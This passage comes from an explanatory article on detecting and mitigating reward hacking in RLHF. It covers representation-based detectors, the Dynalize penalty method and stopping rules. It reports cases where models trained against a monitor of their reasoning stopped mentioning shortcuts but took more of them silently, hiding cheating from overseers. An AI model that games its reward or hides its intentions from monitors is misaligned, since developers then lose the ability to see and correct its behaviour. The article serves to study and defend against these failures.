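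Miao and colleagues use the share of flagged completions to measure how severe the hacking is and to decide when to stop training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, completions that exploited the reward model consistently stood out, while normal completions from trained policies stayed close to the starting policy's. However, GPT-4 decided which completions counted as hacked, so the results show agreement with GPT-4's judgments.

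The method detects unfamiliarity, so it might also flag a policy that has learned a better way to answer. In iterated RLHF, developers would probably need to recompute the reference from recently compared completions, or several successful rounds could look like worsening reward hacking. The method should also miss most convincing errors, because a wrong answer that people like for ordinary reasons, such as its clarity and confidence, may have a normal representation.

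Changes in the policy's weights may also signal failure. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared how a 3-billion-parameter model's weights changed with and without reward hacking on mathematics problems. Without hacking, the main direction of change at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the direction at step 80. With hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it was below 0.1. The result is preliminary and comes from a task with a deliberate loophole and no preference reward model, so it is too early to use this measure as an alarm for RLHF.

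### Asking a language model what the reward model overrates

Numbers can show that something is wrong without identifying it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* introduces Dynalize, a method in which one language model reads another's training samples and describes the problem in words. It works like this:

1. Every five training steps, a large model receives 32 recent completions, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and which ones scored above the average for their prompt.
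2. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring completions and describes each one so that a judge could recognise it in a single reply. It must find the flaw under at least two prompts.
3. A second pass discards any flaw that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller model checks every completion against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5.
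5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the completions in a step trigger it.

The first three steps run in the background, so they don't delay training. The researchers tried the method on the counselling and story-writing tasks described earlier, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. They measured quality with outside benchmarks that didn't affect the reward. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

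| | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model alone | Stories, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Proxy score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

On both tasks, Dynalize produced the better policy, even though that policy had the lower proxy score. Benchmark scores still fell slightly from their peaks, so Dynalize reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it.

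Dynalize found 20 flaws in counselling and 15 in the stories. Counselling replies asked several questions at once, credited patients with insights they hadn't expressed, or offered a list of options. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty covered that opening. Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length to the story list at step 25, dropped it, and added it again at step 45, so a flaw can come back once its penalty is gone.

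By the end, more than 90% of the counselling replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone had at least one of the listed flaws, and the average reply had more than four. With Dynalize, the average was under two. This comparison favours Dynalize because the same judge had penalised those flaws in training. The benchmark is better evidence, and the counselling result also held with two other AI judges. But no clinicians assessed the final policies, and a language model simulated the patients.

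Some of the penalties are debatable, so someone should read the list before relying on it. One discourages disclaimers such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which a counsellor might have good reason to use. Rare flaws can also go undetected. A flaw in 1% of completions would appear at least twice in a sample of 32 about 4% of the time, so checking 40 such samples would probably catch it. A flaw in 0.1% of completions would have only about a 2% chance of appearing at least twice in any of the 40 samples.

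The researchers also tried to fix the reward model itself. They retrained it on the roughly 30,000 original comparisons plus about 15,000 new pairs of completions to the same prompts, each pairing a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one. The policy exploited the new reward model too, mostly in different ways, and Dynalize still gave better results than training on that model alone. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on the standard test set, 78.5% and 78.6%, and both could be exploited, so good accuracy on a fixed test set is little reassurance.

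This was only a partial test of iterating, because the better reply in each new pair was picked using the penalties and the old reward model. In a real round, people would pick the better reply, and their choices might correct errors that this procedure copied from the old model.

### Why a warning signal should stay out of the reward

Developers who have a detector for some kind of cheating may want to subtract a penalty from the reward each time it raises an alarm. A policy can then score better by not cheating, or by cheating in ways the detector misses. Suppose 10% of a policy's completions involve cheating and the detector catches 80% of those. Cheating adds 1 point to the reward, each alarm subtracts 2, and training continues to the optimum with $\beta = 0.5$.

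| | Before training | Trained without the alarm penalty | Trained with the alarm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions that cheat | 10% | 45% | 15% |
| Completions that set off the alarm | 8% | 36% | 1% |
| Share of cheating that the detector catches | 80% | 80% | 7% |

The penalty helps somewhat, since cheating would have reached 45% without it. But developers watching the alarm would see it fall by almost 90% even though cheating had risen by half.

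Google reported a real case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often terms related to hacking appeared in the reasoning, so a monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. Over the same period, however, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the true rate, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number taken silently rose from 11 to 46.

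The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run that computed the penalty without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in 2025, when heavily training a model against a monitor of its reasoning taught it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

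Google uses its monitors' findings to strengthen its safeguards but avoids training on the monitors' outputs, according to a passage quoted in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of the company's safety documents. The equivalent in RLHF is to use an alarm to choose which completions people should compare, or to find a fault in the labelling instructions.

Dynalize puts its penalties into the reward, and this improved the policies. The invented figures show how this can be worthwhile even though, once a penalty is part of training, its alarm rate no longer shows how common the underlying problem is. The researchers could still see whether quality had improved because they kept the benchmarks out of the reward. Miao and colleagues also offer a version of their method that penalises unusual representations during training, and the same caution applies to it.

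A measurement becomes less reliable even when developers use it only to choose between snapshots. If they test ten equally good snapshots with 400 separate comparisons each, the highest measured win rate will be almost 4 percentage points too high on average. Developers should test the chosen snapshot again with new comparisons.

### What each pattern calls for

The right response depends on which judges disagree.

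| What developers see | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model predicts gains that labellers don't confirm, and its accuracy is low on fresh comparisons | Unfamiliar completions | Stop the round, return to the last snapshot that labellers preferred, and collect labels on the newest completions |
| The reward model ranks ordinary pairs well, but labellers reject many of its highest-scoring completions | Selection for error | Stop earlier, and use a larger reward model or an ensemble |
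| Completions repeat across prompts, and labellers see little difference within pairs | Lost diversity | Restart from an earlier policy, and include older snapshots in the next comparisons |
| Labellers and the reward model agree, but experts don't | Misled labellers | Change the judge before collecting more comparisons |

The time to stop is when people no longer prefer each snapshot to the one before. If the result is too close to call, the earlier snapshot is usually safer, since it has had less training against the reward model's errors. A gap between predicted and actual gains isn't enough reason to stop, because Anthropic and Meta both saw one in rounds that improved the policy. Fixing the stopping rule before the round starts helps prevent good ratings from outweighing experts' concerns, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

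The main reason to restart the policy is that its completions have lost diversity. If they are still varied, going back to a snapshot from earlier in the round may be enough.

When experts disagree with labellers, developers should first ask for reasons, because experts can also be wrong or have different tastes. In the tax example, the accountants could point to the rule that made an answer wrong. The company could then give labellers that rule, or send such questions to accountants. It would also have to relabel or remove the old comparisons in which labellers had rewarded false precision, or the next reward model would learn the same mistake.
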